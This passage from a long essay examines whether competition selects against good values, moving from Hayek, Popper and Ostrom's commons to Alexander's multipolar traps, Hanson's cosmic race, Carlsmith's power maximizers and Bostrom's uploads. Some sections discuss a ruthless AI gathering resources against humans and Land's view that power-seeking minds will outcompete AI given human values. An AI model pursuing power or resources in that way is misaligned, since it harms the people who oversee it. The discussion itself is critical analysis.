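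Population is a more serious difficulty because Hayek made it the test of competing rules, writing that "the numbers kept alive by differing systems of rules decide which system will dominate". Rich commercial societies now have few children. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady. At 1.5, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and after three generations it is 36 per cent of the original size. Hayek knew that wealthy groups stop growing, but he expected commercial societies to gain people at their edges, where poor newcomers joined them and gradually took on their customs, including smaller families. He also thought that the supply of newcomers was running out. Once it did, his test would favour groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years. A defender of markets would then have to say that the test was wrong, or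 that imitation matters more than births.

### Popper's open society

Thomas Sowell's review of the book in Reason, *The Moral Glue*, compares trusting tradition to choosing a brand of shoe because it is comfortable, without studying shoemaking or feet. Unlike a bad shoe, which the wearer feels the same day and can take off, a bad rule may last for generations, and the people it hurts may have no say. The philosopher Karl Popper, a friend of Hayek's, trusted free societies because they can discover bad rules and change them.

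In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that political thinkers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers do not do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. An open society is one in which people can criticize institutions and rulers and replace them peacefully. Popper valued elections because they let voters dismiss a government without bloodshed, and he didn't assume that majorities choose well. His argument therefore requires that people can get rid of bad rules and leaders, but not that good ones tend to win.

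Popper wanted reforms to be small for the same reason. Suppose a government cuts class sizes in 50 of its 500 schools. If the children read no better after three years, the government can stop, having lost little. If it changes class sizes, textbooks and teachers' pay in all 500 schools at once and reading gets worse, nobody can tell which change was to blame. The ministers have also staked their careers on the plan, so they have a reason to hide the results.

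Hayek accepted much of this. In *Hayek and the Forces of History*, the economist James Buchanan raises the common worry that Hayek's theory leaves people with nothing to do but wait for cultural evolution. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* replies that a new variant can come from deliberate reform as well as from accident, so the theory gives no reason to reject reform as such. Hayek himself cites Popper in support of "piecemeal improvement" of moral traditions, and for the view that in science "our aim must be to make our successive mistakes as quickly as possible". But Popper wanted people to give up bad rules and survive, whereas in Hayek's account of history a bad rule often disappears because the people who follow it starve, scatter or lose their land.

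To correct a society's errors, people have to be able to report failures. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao Zedong. Mao dismissed him, and the famine went on for about two more years. People also have to be able to leave, which limits the harm to them and reveals what official figures may conceal. And they need more than one try. Popper saw that a majority could vote for a tyrant who then abolishes elections, leaving voters unable to correct their mistake. Having many separate countries helps with all of this, because people can compare results and move, which they could not do under a single world authority.

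Societies must also be able to survive their mistakes. If each new experiment carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin through 100 experiments is about 37 per cent. It is then bad advice to make mistakes quickly, unless people can first make each one less dangerous. Dividing the world into separate countries gives little protection when one country's mistake harms everyone, as emitting gases that damaged the ozone layer did.

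Popper's method is also meant to correct mistakes, and people in a multipolar trap may not be making any. Everyone in Alexander's country of electric shocks already knows the rules are bad, and a secret ballot would let them stop together safely. But voters can dismiss only their own government, so two countries in an arms race have no shared vote that could end it.

### Too little selection

Hanson's main worry is that cultures now face too little competition. He is concerned with features that can vary effectively only across large groups, such as a society's shared attitudes to marriage or government. In *More Fatal Conceits* he says that over the last few centuries these features have become less varied and faced weaker selection, while cultures and their surroundings have changed faster. He calls the result cultural drift, in which norms keep changing but little removes the changes that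 make a culture less able to survive.

Suppose every culture changes one basic norm each generation, more or less at random, and six changes in ten do harm. Among a thousand separate peoples, about 400 avoid harm, and the rest can copy or join them. If the thousand have merged into three huge cultures, the chance that all three make a harmful change is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, and then there is no more successful culture to copy. Even when one of the three does better, the other two may be too rich and strong to feel much pressure to follow. If norms change every twenty years but their effects take sixty to appear, people will have trouble telling which change did the damage.

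Hayek warned that socialism appeals to ancient instincts and flatters people about their powers of reason, but he didn't explain why modern societies should be especially open to such appeals. Hanson suggests weak selection as the explanation. Weak selection would also put many other inherited norms at risk, and here Hanson is more conservative than Hayek, who expected new knowledge to bring large changes in sexual morality. Hanson thinks the usual kinds of rational analysis have done badly at changing morals while keeping cultures adaptive. He accepts that people might learn to do it better but expects this to be hard. If he is right, Popper's method will work for school reforms, whose results appear within a few years, but much less well for norms whose effects take several generations to appear.

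Hanson's post makes drift plausible but gives no figures for how far cultural variety has declined or how much selection has weakened. It also judges norms by how adaptive they are. Hayek's remark about cockroaches applies in reverse here, since a norm that is dying out may still be good. Educating girls tends to lower birth rates, but few people would call it a mistake for that reason. Poor fitness is a strong objection to a norm only if the society that holds it is heading for collapse or a worse society will replace it. Restoring selection would also do harm, because more separate cultures would have to form and some would have to fail with people living in them.

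Alexander's fear of competition matters most over very long periods. Hanson fears the reverse, that competition has become too weak to remove customs that do lasting harm. Both could be right, because they are mostly talking about different competitors. A coffee company that pays its pickers much more than its rivals do may go out of business within a year. A civilization whose customs slowly undermine it may last for two centuries, and by then there may be no healthier neighbour to copy.

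## How competition can leave every competitor worse off

Alexander's clearest example of a multipolar trap comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of libertarianism he first wrote around 2010. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the same lake. A farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, each earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste for $300 a month. If every company installs one, each earns $700.

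An owner called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He now earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. The others see this and begin to copy him.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Alexander's figures are correct if each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, or $1,000 in total across the lake. (His wording could also mean $1 in total, in which case nobody would need filters.) An owner who disconnects her filter saves $300 and loses $1 to her own waste, so she gains $299 whatever the others do. The other farms lose $999 between them, so each disconnection leaves the farms as a group $700 a month poorer. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, Steve earns less than the $700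 he started with, but he would earn even less if he reconnected his filter.

### When competitors give up a shared value

Suppose there are *n* competitors, and one who gives up a shared value, such as clean water, saves *c* and does *d* of damage to each competitor, herself included. If she is selfish, she gives it up when *c* is greater than *d*. If everyone does the same, all end up worse off when *c* is less than *nd*, the total damage one of them causes. The trap therefore exists when *d* < *c* < *nd*. On the lake, *d* is $1, *c* is $300 and *nd* is $1,000, so the owners are caught in it. If a filter cost $1,200, they would be better off without filters, and if it cost 50 cents, they would all buy one without any pressure.

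The incentive to filter depends on how many farms a person owns. An owner of *m* farms loses *m* dollars a month to the pollution from each one, so anyone with more than 300 farms will install filters without being made to. Three owners with a third of the farms each would all filter, but four owners with a quarter each would not. Smaller owners can still leave the filtering to a bigger one. If somebody with 301 farms installs filters and nobody else does, she earns $1 a month on each farm, while each of the 699 polluting farms earns $301.

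Merging the farms solves only part of the problem. An owner big enough to clean the lake may also be big enough to raise the price of fish, and she has no financial reason to care about swimmers. Splitting the lake into private plots wouldn't work, as Alexander points out, because the waste drifts across the boundaries. Private ownership protects a resource best when the harm stays on the owner's property, as overgrazing does in a fenced field.

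In the example so far, an owner who cares about the lake can keep her filter and accept a smaller profit, but price competition can remove that option. Suppose the polluting farms cut the price of fish until they earn only $200 a month. A farm with a filter that sells at the same price now loses $100 a month and eventually closes. Alexander gives the similar example of a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more but would lose his customers to cheaper rivals.

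But the lower price also helps the people who eat fish. A pact among the farms to keep fish expensive would have the same structure as a pact to use filters, since each farm would gain by breaking it and all of them would lose if everyone did. Most people would want the price pact to fail and the filter pact to hold. Whether competitors should stop competing therefore depends on how it would affect everyone else, not just on whether they would all like to stop.

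Steve proposes a filter pact once 400 farms have disconnected their filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signers earn $699, and soon the signers begin to drop out. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter. A fine of slightly more than $299 a month would be enough. But the king could also tax each farm $690 a month and still leave its owner $10 better off than in the polluted lake. Enforcement can therefore create a large gain without determining who gets it.

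### Different kinds of trap

The fish farms share a commons, a resource that many people use and nobody can easily keep others out of. Ocean fisheries are similar. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* cites the collapse of the northern cod off Canada, where fishers knew about the danger but expected competitors to catch whatever they left. Alexander thinks strict government quotas would have saved the fishery. Canada had set quotas since the 1970s, but they were too high, partly because its scientists overestimated how many cod were left. The King of the Lake has an easier job than Canada's regulators did because he already knows how much the waste costs.

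In an arms race, a competitor's strength matters only relative to the others'. If two hostile countries both cut military spending from 10 to 5 per cent of income, neither becomes weaker compared with the other. Similarly, when all the families bidding for houses near good schools take second jobs, the same houses cost more. Cheating does more damage in an arms race, because one cheat like Mike costs each of his neighbours a dollar a month, while a country that secretly keeps its army may conquer the other. Rivals therefore need much better inspection to end an arms race than to clean a lake.

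Population growth can create a trap even if nearly everyone shows restraint. Alexander imagines rats on an island that can feed ten thousand. Once it is full, a sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses fewer of its young, and after enough generations no rat makes art. He also mentions Quiverfull, a Christian movement that encourages very large families. If 2 per cent of a population have eight children per couple and everyone else has two, the 2 per cent become about 57 per cent in three generations. But this assumes that the children stay. Alexander says that, by the movement's own account, 80 per cent of very religious children leave. At that rate, each couple produces only 1.6 new members and the movement shrinks.

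The last type of trap is a race between jurisdictions, in which governments cut taxes and regulations to attract each other's businesses. This is easier to test than the island of rats. The Nintil reply to Alexander cites research that found no such race in air pollution, but some evidence of one in workers' legal protections. Competition for businesses may also lead governments to remove regulations that did more harm than good, so it isn't always a race to the bottom.

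Some of the fourteen cases on Alexander's list don't belong there. In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay, so both may keep bidding well past a dollar. The Nintil reply points out that a warning beforehand would keep people out. Alexander also lists subsidies to large companies, but the companies that receive them are better off.

### The brakes and how technology may weaken them

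Alexander gives four reasons why people haven't already sacrificed everything they could to competition. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat until faster breeders arrive. Alexander thinks modern people live in a similar period of plenty, which he calls "the dream time", borrowing Hanson's phrase. They can spend time on music or philosophy because rivals who don't can rarely ruin them.

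Physical limits also restrain how much harm competition can do. A slaveholder who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so beyond some point cruelty reduces his profit. A sect that tries to grow by having more children is limited to about one baby per woman every nine months.

The third brake is that firms need customers and workers, and politicians need voters. Customers protect other people less well than they protect themselves, even when they care. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* describes a company with a million customers, each spending $100 a year, that does something appalling to earn an extra $10 million. A customer who switches to the nearest rival pays $50 more and costs the company $100 in sales, which it won't notice. Alexander calculates that a boycott would need more than 100,000 people to outweigh the company's gain, but he counts lost sales as lost profit. If the company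 makes $20 on each $100 sale, the boycott would need more than half a million. A law is easier for the customers, because each of them can vote for it without guessing how many others will join.

Alexander values coordination most among the restraints on competition. He includes guilds, religions and friendships as well as governments. For example, students who shun cheaters have a rule and a punishment for breaking it.

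He expects technology to weaken all four. Stimulants and tracking devices would let a slaveholder push people harder, and a machine needs no sleep. If minds could run on computers and copy themselves, their numbers could grow until nobody had anything to spare. Better propaganda would let politicians win votes without doing much for voters. He admits that the internet helps people organize, but it also allows markets that no government can trace or shut down. Coordination fails once somebody outside the agreement is stronger than everyone in it.

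These are possibilities, and technology has also strengthened some of the restraints on harmful competition. A cheap sensor could tell the King of the Lake within minutes that Mike had disconnected his filter. Contraception has helped keep population growth well behind the growth of output in rich countries. Alexander's prediction will come true only if new ways to gain by sacrificing a value arrive faster than new ways to catch people doing it. He gives examples of the first but doesn't compare the two, and which arrives faster may differ between weapons and waste.

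### A race between the stars

Sixteen years before Alexander's essay, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) described a competition with almost none of these brakes. Hanson imagines colonists who spread from star to star by sending out small ships called seeds, which settle at an "oasis" around a star, grow into colonies and launch seeds of their own. In this model, nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before someone settles it. Nobody can travel faster than light, so a distant government would hear about a violation years late.

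Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart. One group of colonists builds a ship as soon as it can and spends most of its resources on speed, so each step takes 30 years. Another group stays to enjoy each new home and moves on every 100 years. After 3,000 years the first group is 1,000 light years out. The second is only 300 light years out, and the first has already taken every place worth settling ahead of it. The first group needn't have planned to shut the second out. Hanson argues that only colonists who sustain the highest average speed will remain near the frontier.

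His essay *The Great Filter* adds that colonists may send faster and riskier ships on longer journeys for a chance to arrive first. They waste resources because the number of stars doesn't grow when everyone hurries. If they could divide the stars among themselves beforehand and enforce the division, they could travel more cheaply and have more left to live on. (Whether colonists with good values would lose even a race that wasted nothing is a separate question.)

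The prediction depends on many rounds of selection. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that the trips in Hanson's model are short, so settlement takes many generations. With ships that could travel much farther in one trip, settlement would take fewer generations and limited resources, although competition among the settlers might still change how they behaved. In a later chapter, Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". The colonists are in the same position as the fish farmers, except that nobody can rule them all once they have scattered.

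### Commons that users govern themselves

Real users of a commons often do better than Alexander's fish farmers. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) reported experiments in which people shared a resource and could make money by overusing it. When participants could talk to each other, they took less and earned more in total, although standard game theory predicts that talking won't help because nobody enforces the promises. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world also gave her reason to doubt that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

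Ostrom began by studying groundwater in California. In the 1940s, hundreds of water companies, cities and factories pumped from the West Basin, under the coast near Los Angeles. They took water faster than it was replenished, so the water table sank below sea level, and salt water moved inland and spoiled wells. A producer who pumped less on her own would not have saved the basin. She would have left more water for her neighbours and risked a smaller legal right later, since California courts based rights partly on past use.

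The producers formed an association to meet and share what they knew about the basin. Some had also gone to court over how much each could pump, and state engineers investigated for the judge. The producers' lawyers then drafted an agreement to cut pumping that would take effect only once the holders of about 80 per cent of the water rights had signed, so a producer could sign without fear of being the only one to cut back. Enough had signed by 1955. In 1961 the court made limits permanent and applied them even to those who had refused to sign. An official called a watermaster reported what each producer pumped, and a new public district taxed pumping to pay for replacement water. Engineers injected fresh water through a line of wells to hold back the sea.

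This case fits neither unrestricted competition nor rule by a central authority. The producers worked out most of the rules themselves, using local knowledge that a distant ministry would have lacked, as Hayek would have hoped. But they wrote the rules deliberately, and they needed a court to bind the last few producers. Users without a court may rely on threats. The fishers of Port Lameron Harbour in Nova Scotia, another of Ostrom's cases, regarded a stretch of sea eleven miles along the coast and more than thirteen miles out as theirs, and actively defended it against outsiders.

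Self-government tends to work when users can see what each person takes, expect to depend on the resource for a long time and can easily punish cheats. The successes Ostrom studied show that a thousand fish farmers might manage without a ruler. She also studied commons whose users failed to organize, so her work doesn't show that users escape most traps on their own.

### How much unselfishness it takes

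The Nintil reply proposes a contract for the lake much like the one in the West Basin. Every owner promises to install a filter, but the promise binds nobody until all of them have signed. After that, a court can fine anyone who breaks it. If Mike refuses to sign, the contract fails, everyone goes on polluting, and he earns nothing instead of $999. A stubborn owner can still demand money for his signature. If each of the other 999 paid him $100 a month, he would earn $100,600 and they would earn $600 each, which is still far better than nothing. But if fifty owners tried this, the contract might never take effect. The reply leaves such cases to the courts, which would first have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute.

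The same author, who also answered Alexander's FAQ in *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, thinks niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish. In the lake example, such an owner might value a dollar lost by another owner at 5 cents of her own money. Disconnecting her filter would cost the others $999 in total, which she would count as about $50. With the dollar she loses herself, the total is $51, still much less than the $300 she saves. She would keep the filter for the others' sake only if she valued each of their dollars at about 30 cents or more.

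A little unselfishness has more effect when owners can enforce rules on each other. Suppose that everyone except Mike uses a filter, and that another owner could make him use one by spending $20 worth of time each month on inspections. A purely selfish owner wouldn't, because she would gain only $1. The 5 per cent altruist counts her own dollar, plus about $50 for the benefit to the other 998 owners, minus about $15 for what it costs Mike. The total is about $36, more than the inspections cost her, so she inspects his farm. Nintil's optimism is therefore more plausible when people can make rules and police each other than when they can only decide separately whether to pollute.

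He also thinks the country of electric shocks would collapse. Somebody would admit at a family dinner that the rules were mad, the family would agree, and the idea would spread from one trusted friend to another. This is possible, but if each conversation is 99 per cent safe, the chance of getting through 300 of them without a betrayal is about 5 per cent. Small groups with strong loyalties could escape more easily than a country of frightened strangers.

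### Whether bad equilibria prove anything about competition

Game theorists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander's fourteen cases as bad equilibria. Hanson read Alexander's essay as an attack on competition in general, and complained that Alexander had no empirical or theoretical proof that competition would destroy everything people value. He replied that competition has shaped life on Earth for about four billion years and has produced lives that he thinks were mostly worth living. Some readers told him that Alexander only meant that bad equilibria are bad. Hanson answered that, if so, the essay expressed a mood well but didn't support Alexander's plan to put a single powerful AI in charge of everything.

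The complaint is a fair objection to the plan. Fourteen traps don't show that traps outweigh the benefits of competition, and an all-powerful gardener might do more harm than any of them. Hanson would rather test possible solutions on a small scale and persuade people to copy the ones that work. This could help with a new filter or a better school system, but it would help less in an arms race, where the first country to disarm on its own may not survive. Hanson's history also can't refute the essay's claim that technology will remove the limits that have kept competition tolerable so far.

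For much of this chapter's evidence, however, Hayek's followers don't need to choose between Hanson and Alexander. Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances, and his followers can likewise accept a law that requires filters on the lake, because it applies to every owner alike and lets them compete on price and quality. They may prefer a court or an association of users to a ministry, and they will want evidence that the rule does more good than harm, but Alexander could agree to all of that.

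Such a rule is much harder to apply to governments. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* describes climate conferences at which rich and poor countries each want the other to carry the burden, and no higher authority can fine either side. Governments have sometimes managed to cooperate anyway. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut back the gases that were destroying the ozone layer and to restrict trade in those gases with countries that stayed out, which gave countries a reason to join. But this was easier because manufacturers were already developing substitutes, and a country that joined didn't have to fear invasion by one that didn't. Hayek's followers and Alexander disagree mainly about competitors who have no one above them and far more to lose by holding back, such as hostile armies, Hanson's colonists or rival states racing to build advanced AI.

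## Whether lasting competition selects against good values

Every owner on Alexander's lake would rather have clean water, so an enforced pact can leave them all better off. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete in the long run, and he separated traps like this one from a harder problem. The lake, like an arms race, is a case of negative-sum competition, whose result is worse for every participant than some available alternative. Agreements to stop may be hard to reach, but nobody wants them to fail, and Carlsmith expects better technology to make them easier to reach.

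A competitor that likes the race is a harder problem. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and that value growth and control for their own sake. He soon regretted the word because it makes a rival sound like a pest, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. A power maximizer wouldn't mind burning a planet as rocket fuel, whereas even a machine that wants only to make paper clips, a stock example in writing about AI, would rather turn the planet into paper clips.

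Suppose two civilizations race for 100 empty star systems, and racing makes each burn half the material in the systems it takes. Each ends up with 50 systems but only 25 systems' worth of usable material. If both want to build something, an equal split without a race would double what each has to build with. A power maximizer that cares only about how many systems it controls gets 50 either way, so it has no reason to agree to the split.

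The power maximizer might still agree to take 60 systems. The other civilization would then keep 40 undamaged systems, which is better than 25 systems' worth, and it would settle for 26 if pressed. So a deal is possible, but the power maximizer can demand nearly all the gains from it. In Forethought's *consciousness and competition*, an interview about the talk, Carlsmith says that the side that wanted to use the resources is in the worst bargaining position. If its rival enjoys the burning itself, or won't keep its word, there may be no deal at all.

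### How a small advantage adds up

Power maximizers wouldn't need to attack anyone to end up with most of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of it and grow by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent. If growth is continuous, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and is *e*^(0.01*t*) times as large after *t* years. The two groups are equally wealthy when *e*^(0.01*t*) = 99, which takes about 460 years. After another 460 years, the power maximizers have 99 per cent of the wealth.

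| Years | Power maximizers' share | Slower group's wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 3% | 7 times |
| 300 | 17% | 400 times |
| 460 | 50% | 9,900 times |
| 600 | 80% | 163,000 times |
| 920 | 99% | 98 million times |

The slower group gets much richer throughout. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) says one type of agent can outcompete another either by taking its resources until it dies out or by outgrowing it, so that it survives as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. He thinks the second would also be a disaster, because the faster-growing type would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use. Someone content with 98 million times today's wealth may disagree.

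The result in the table depends on several assumptions. The slower group's wealth keeps growing only if its property is secure, and a rival with 99 per cent of all wealth could threaten that security by spending on weapons and lobbyists. Even perfect property rights don't cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as distant stars.

Growth also has to last. By year 920 the total would be about ten billion times its starting size. If everyone's growth stopped when the total reached a thousand times its starting size, it would stop after about 333 years, when the power maximizers held only 22 per cent. To get the rest, they would then have to take it from its owners.

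Finally, it matters why the slower group grows more slowly. Suppose both groups earn 3 per cent on their investments, but one spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year on music and holidays. It could keep its 99 per cent by saving that money now and spending it after the competition is over. Only some of its members need to do this for their values to survive. Suppose music lovers who save everything start with 1 per cent of the wealth, power maximizers with another 1 per cent, and people who spend with the remaining 98 per cent. After 920 years, the savers and the power maximizers each have just under half of the wealth, and the spenders have about half a per cent. This sort of competition selects against impatience, and patient music lovers do as well as power maximizers.

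The savers do have to keep wanting music for 920 years without hearing much of it. A family that praises each generation for its thrift may end up valuing thrift more than whatever it was saving for. If the competition never ends, the savers also won't reach a point where they can spend what they saved.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Saving now and spending later is an example of the more general strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) borrowed the name from an argument in the mathematics of games. The argument shows that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a method that always wins. If such a method existed, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use the method as if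 she were the second player, because an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

The argument for competition over the long-term future also relies on symmetry. Suppose people with good values control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a ruthless AI controls 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1 per cent. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, no competitor has an advantage, and the people can expect to keep 99 per cent between them. They need not know yet what they want to do with the future, as long as they gather influence they can later use for any purpose.

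People might fail to copy a strategy because they don't understand it. A coffee grower can see how her neighbour prunes, but she might not be able to follow the plans of something much cleverer than she is. People may also not care enough about the distant future to compete for it. Christiano expects this to reduce their share once, without changing how the rest of the competition works, but that one reduction could be large.

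Carlsmith is more concerned with disadvantages that come from good values themselves. An honest agent may refuse to lie or steal when its rival does both. The most competitive political system may run on exploitation or fear, and anyone who copied it would be doing what they wanted to prevent. Liberal societies have done well for the last two centuries or so, but he points out that this is a short time, and that only a few of the possible ways to run a society have been tried in it.

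Good agents may also have fragile people to protect. Carlsmith uses the example of parents who hire a guard for their children. The guard does the work, directed by the parents' values, for the children's sake. The parents' own weakness doesn't matter, because they can hire a guard as strong as anyone else's, or a stronger machine. But their children still need protecting, while a rival without children can send all its guards to attack.

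A civilization that sends out colonists may also use resources to make sure that their descendants still share its values in a thousand years, and a rival that doesn't care can save those resources. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others. A less reflective rival can act sooner, even when it's making a mistake by its own standards. A rival may also burn most of a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one, which would get it there about 10,000 years earlier on a million-year journey.

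How much these handicaps matter depends largely on whether they recur. If the people with 99 per cent of resources spend a tenth of their wealth once on shelters for everyone on Earth, their share falls only to 98.9 per cent. If their values instead make their wealth grow one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's, their share falls to 1 per cent after 920 years. Protecting a fixed number of people looks more like a one-time expense, because it costs a smaller fraction of a growing civilization's wealth as time goes on, while guarding against changes in values in every new colony looks more like a recurring one. Moral constraints can also be an advantage, since traders who keep their promises may find more partners.

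Carlsmith admits that choosing the rival himself makes his argument easier. Some possible values will surely have an advantage over any others, but a competitor with those values has to exist before it can win. He thinks selection may produce one gradually. A firm might seek profit to fund medical research, and find that managers who like profit for its own sake get better results. If it keeps promoting them, it may end up with nobody who cares about the research.

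### Work without play

Bostrom considers what selection might do to minds once they can copy themselves. In his first scenario, people learn to run human minds on computers, which he calls uploading. An upload might rent an arithmetic module from a specialist to do her accounts. Later she rents a module to find words for her thoughts, and another to make her decisions. Uploads who do everything themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time they lose out to uploads who rent. Eventually the economy might consist of modules trading with one another, none of them conscious. Bostrom says this would be "an uninhabited society", even though it could be rich and technically brilliant.

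He has no objection to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. Whole minds might remain the most efficient arrangement, because a mathematics module works well only with a language module that fits it. But human minds evolved under the limits of human brains, and he sees no strong reason to expect the same design to win once those limits are gone.

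In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but have no fun. People enjoy jokes, games, friendship and art partly because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. Future workers might do better without these tastes, and spend all their time on dull tasks that slightly improve some measure of output.

Bostrom says nothing like this has happened yet because people's desires are poorly suited to their present surroundings. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men want to. Children also take many years to grow up. These facts have kept population growth behind economic growth, so incomes have risen. An upload, by contrast, could make an adult copy of itself almost at once. If the number of uploads doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, the average upload would be about 2,000 times poorer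 after twelve months. Soon no upload could afford to spend an hour on anything that didn't help pay its running costs.

Play might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can carry it, and poetry or dancing may work in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. Many such displays exist to attract mates, whom uploads wouldn't need. Uploads might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities, just as banks ask borrowers for statements instead of judging them by their watches. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest publicly destroyed their own goods.

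He claims that nobody has good grounds to be confident that these scenarios won't happen, not that either will. If one of them is the default, he thinks banning the dangerous types would not be enough. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and new types would keep appearing unless society banned all experimentation. He would rather change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies.

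People who value such minds could pay for them without a tax. Bostrom answers that faster competitors might rob the payers or buy favourable laws, and that the payers' descendants might lose interest. Each payer might also leave the expense to the others, like the fish farm owners.

A single country that imposed the tax would grow more slowly than countries without one, so selection would start again between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, a term he uses broadly enough to include a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. This conclusion depends on the conditions behind the growth table. If a slower-growing country can defend its territory with few resources, its share of the world will shrink, but it won't have to abandon its tax.

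Bostrom himself describes how conscious, playful minds might survive a war over resources despite being less efficient than their rivals. Unlike animals of different species, intelligent agents can make treaties, and advanced ones might be able to prove that they will never change sides. Coalitions would then compete for allies, and some of the playful minds could join the winning side in return for permanent protection. He thinks this would be a wasteful and risky way to reach a result that a singleton could reach directly.

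### Siding with the winner

The British philosopher Nick Land expects much the same process and welcomes it. In blog posts from the 2010s, he argues that everything of value, people included, came from the merciless killing of the less fit, and that whatever escapes this selection decays. Bostrom fears that competition will strip away every aim except survival and growth, but Land replies that there were never any others. He thinks every supposedly final value began as an exaggerated version of something useful, as when animals that needed food came to love eating. He considers it futile to give AI human values because he expects a mind that puts improving its own intelligence first to outcompete one that serves somebody else's purposes.

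Power is useful for nearly any aim, but intelligent agents won't necessarily drop their other aims to pursue it. A person can save for a house without becoming a miser. Land's prediction requires selection to continue until agents who seek only power own nearly everything, and whether it will is the open question Bostrom also raises.

Even if the prediction is right, that is no reason to welcome it. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would still be terrible. Hayek's remark about cockroaches makes a similar point. Carlsmith asks whether worshippers of strength would still approve if the strong put people in camps and ovens. He thinks many of Land's sympathizers would answer that the Nazis won't be strong. That answer is a prediction about who will win and doesn't defend the idea that winners are right. Carlsmith adds that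 anyone who only wants to be on the winning side should back empty space, since physics suggests it will win in the end. Most people who want to speed up AI don't go as far as Land and expect technology to make life better.

### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson instead defends competition because he thinks its results have been good by ordinary human standards. In his reply to Alexander, he credits competition with everything that has ever gone right for life and for humans. He claims that past lives were worth living on average, across at least half a billion years of animals with brains and about a hundred billion humans. He also sees no good reason to think that competition is more likely than an all-powerful AI to end in a world without creatures who value their experiences. He might gamble on such an AI if every alternative were almost certainly worthless, but he doesn't think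 the real situation is anything like that.

Hanson accepts that competition will change what his descendants value. Living things have usually got much of what they wanted because their wants changed along with the world. Suppose people come to communicate mostly in text and gradually lose interest in music, though they still love other arts. Hanson wouldn't call that a terrible future, and certainly not one worth risking everything to prevent. He complains that Alexander never says how general a value has to be before it deserves permanent protection. Few people would want to preserve today's taste in clothes forever, and a very general value, such as the wish to have descendants, will survive competition without protection.

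The complaint is fair, but the music example is mild. Hanson also predicts that competition will produce descendants who value reproduction directly and in the abstract, and that this will happen fairly soon on an evolutionary timescale. After that, he says, their values would never need to change again. Such creatures would be close to Carlsmith's power maximizers. They might still play and make friends when it helped them reproduce, but they would stop whenever it didn't. A reader could accept the decline of music and still want to prevent descendants like these.

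The history Hanson cites is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets would all look back on steady progress, so humans would see such a history whether progress was likely or very lucky. This doesn't refute Hanson's claim that past lives were good, since unhappy observers could also look back on steady progress. But a cod lays millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two grow into adults that breed. If many of the others live long enough to suffer, it isn't obvious that the average life with a brain was worth living.

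Even if competition had a good record, that wouldn't mean the process should continue. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith imagines small fish that give rise to middle-sized fish, which could give rise to big fish that would eat the middle-sized ones. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still want the process to stop there. Also, no past competitor could copy itself in an instant or rent out its judgement. Until now every highly capable competitor has had a brain like an animal's, so we can't learn from history what happens when something without one can do the same work.

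This does little to support Alexander, because there is no record of all-powerful AIs either. Hanson worries that a single world system would decay with no rival to replace it, and a lack of evidence about competition doesn't answer that worry. Hanson and Carlsmith also disagree less about changing values than they first seem to. Carlsmith considers present morality incoherent and badly applied, and he hopes it will change deeply as people learn more. But he wants people to change their values because they have understood something, whereas under selection values can change simply because the people who held the old ones had fewer descendants.

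### Open questions about the winners

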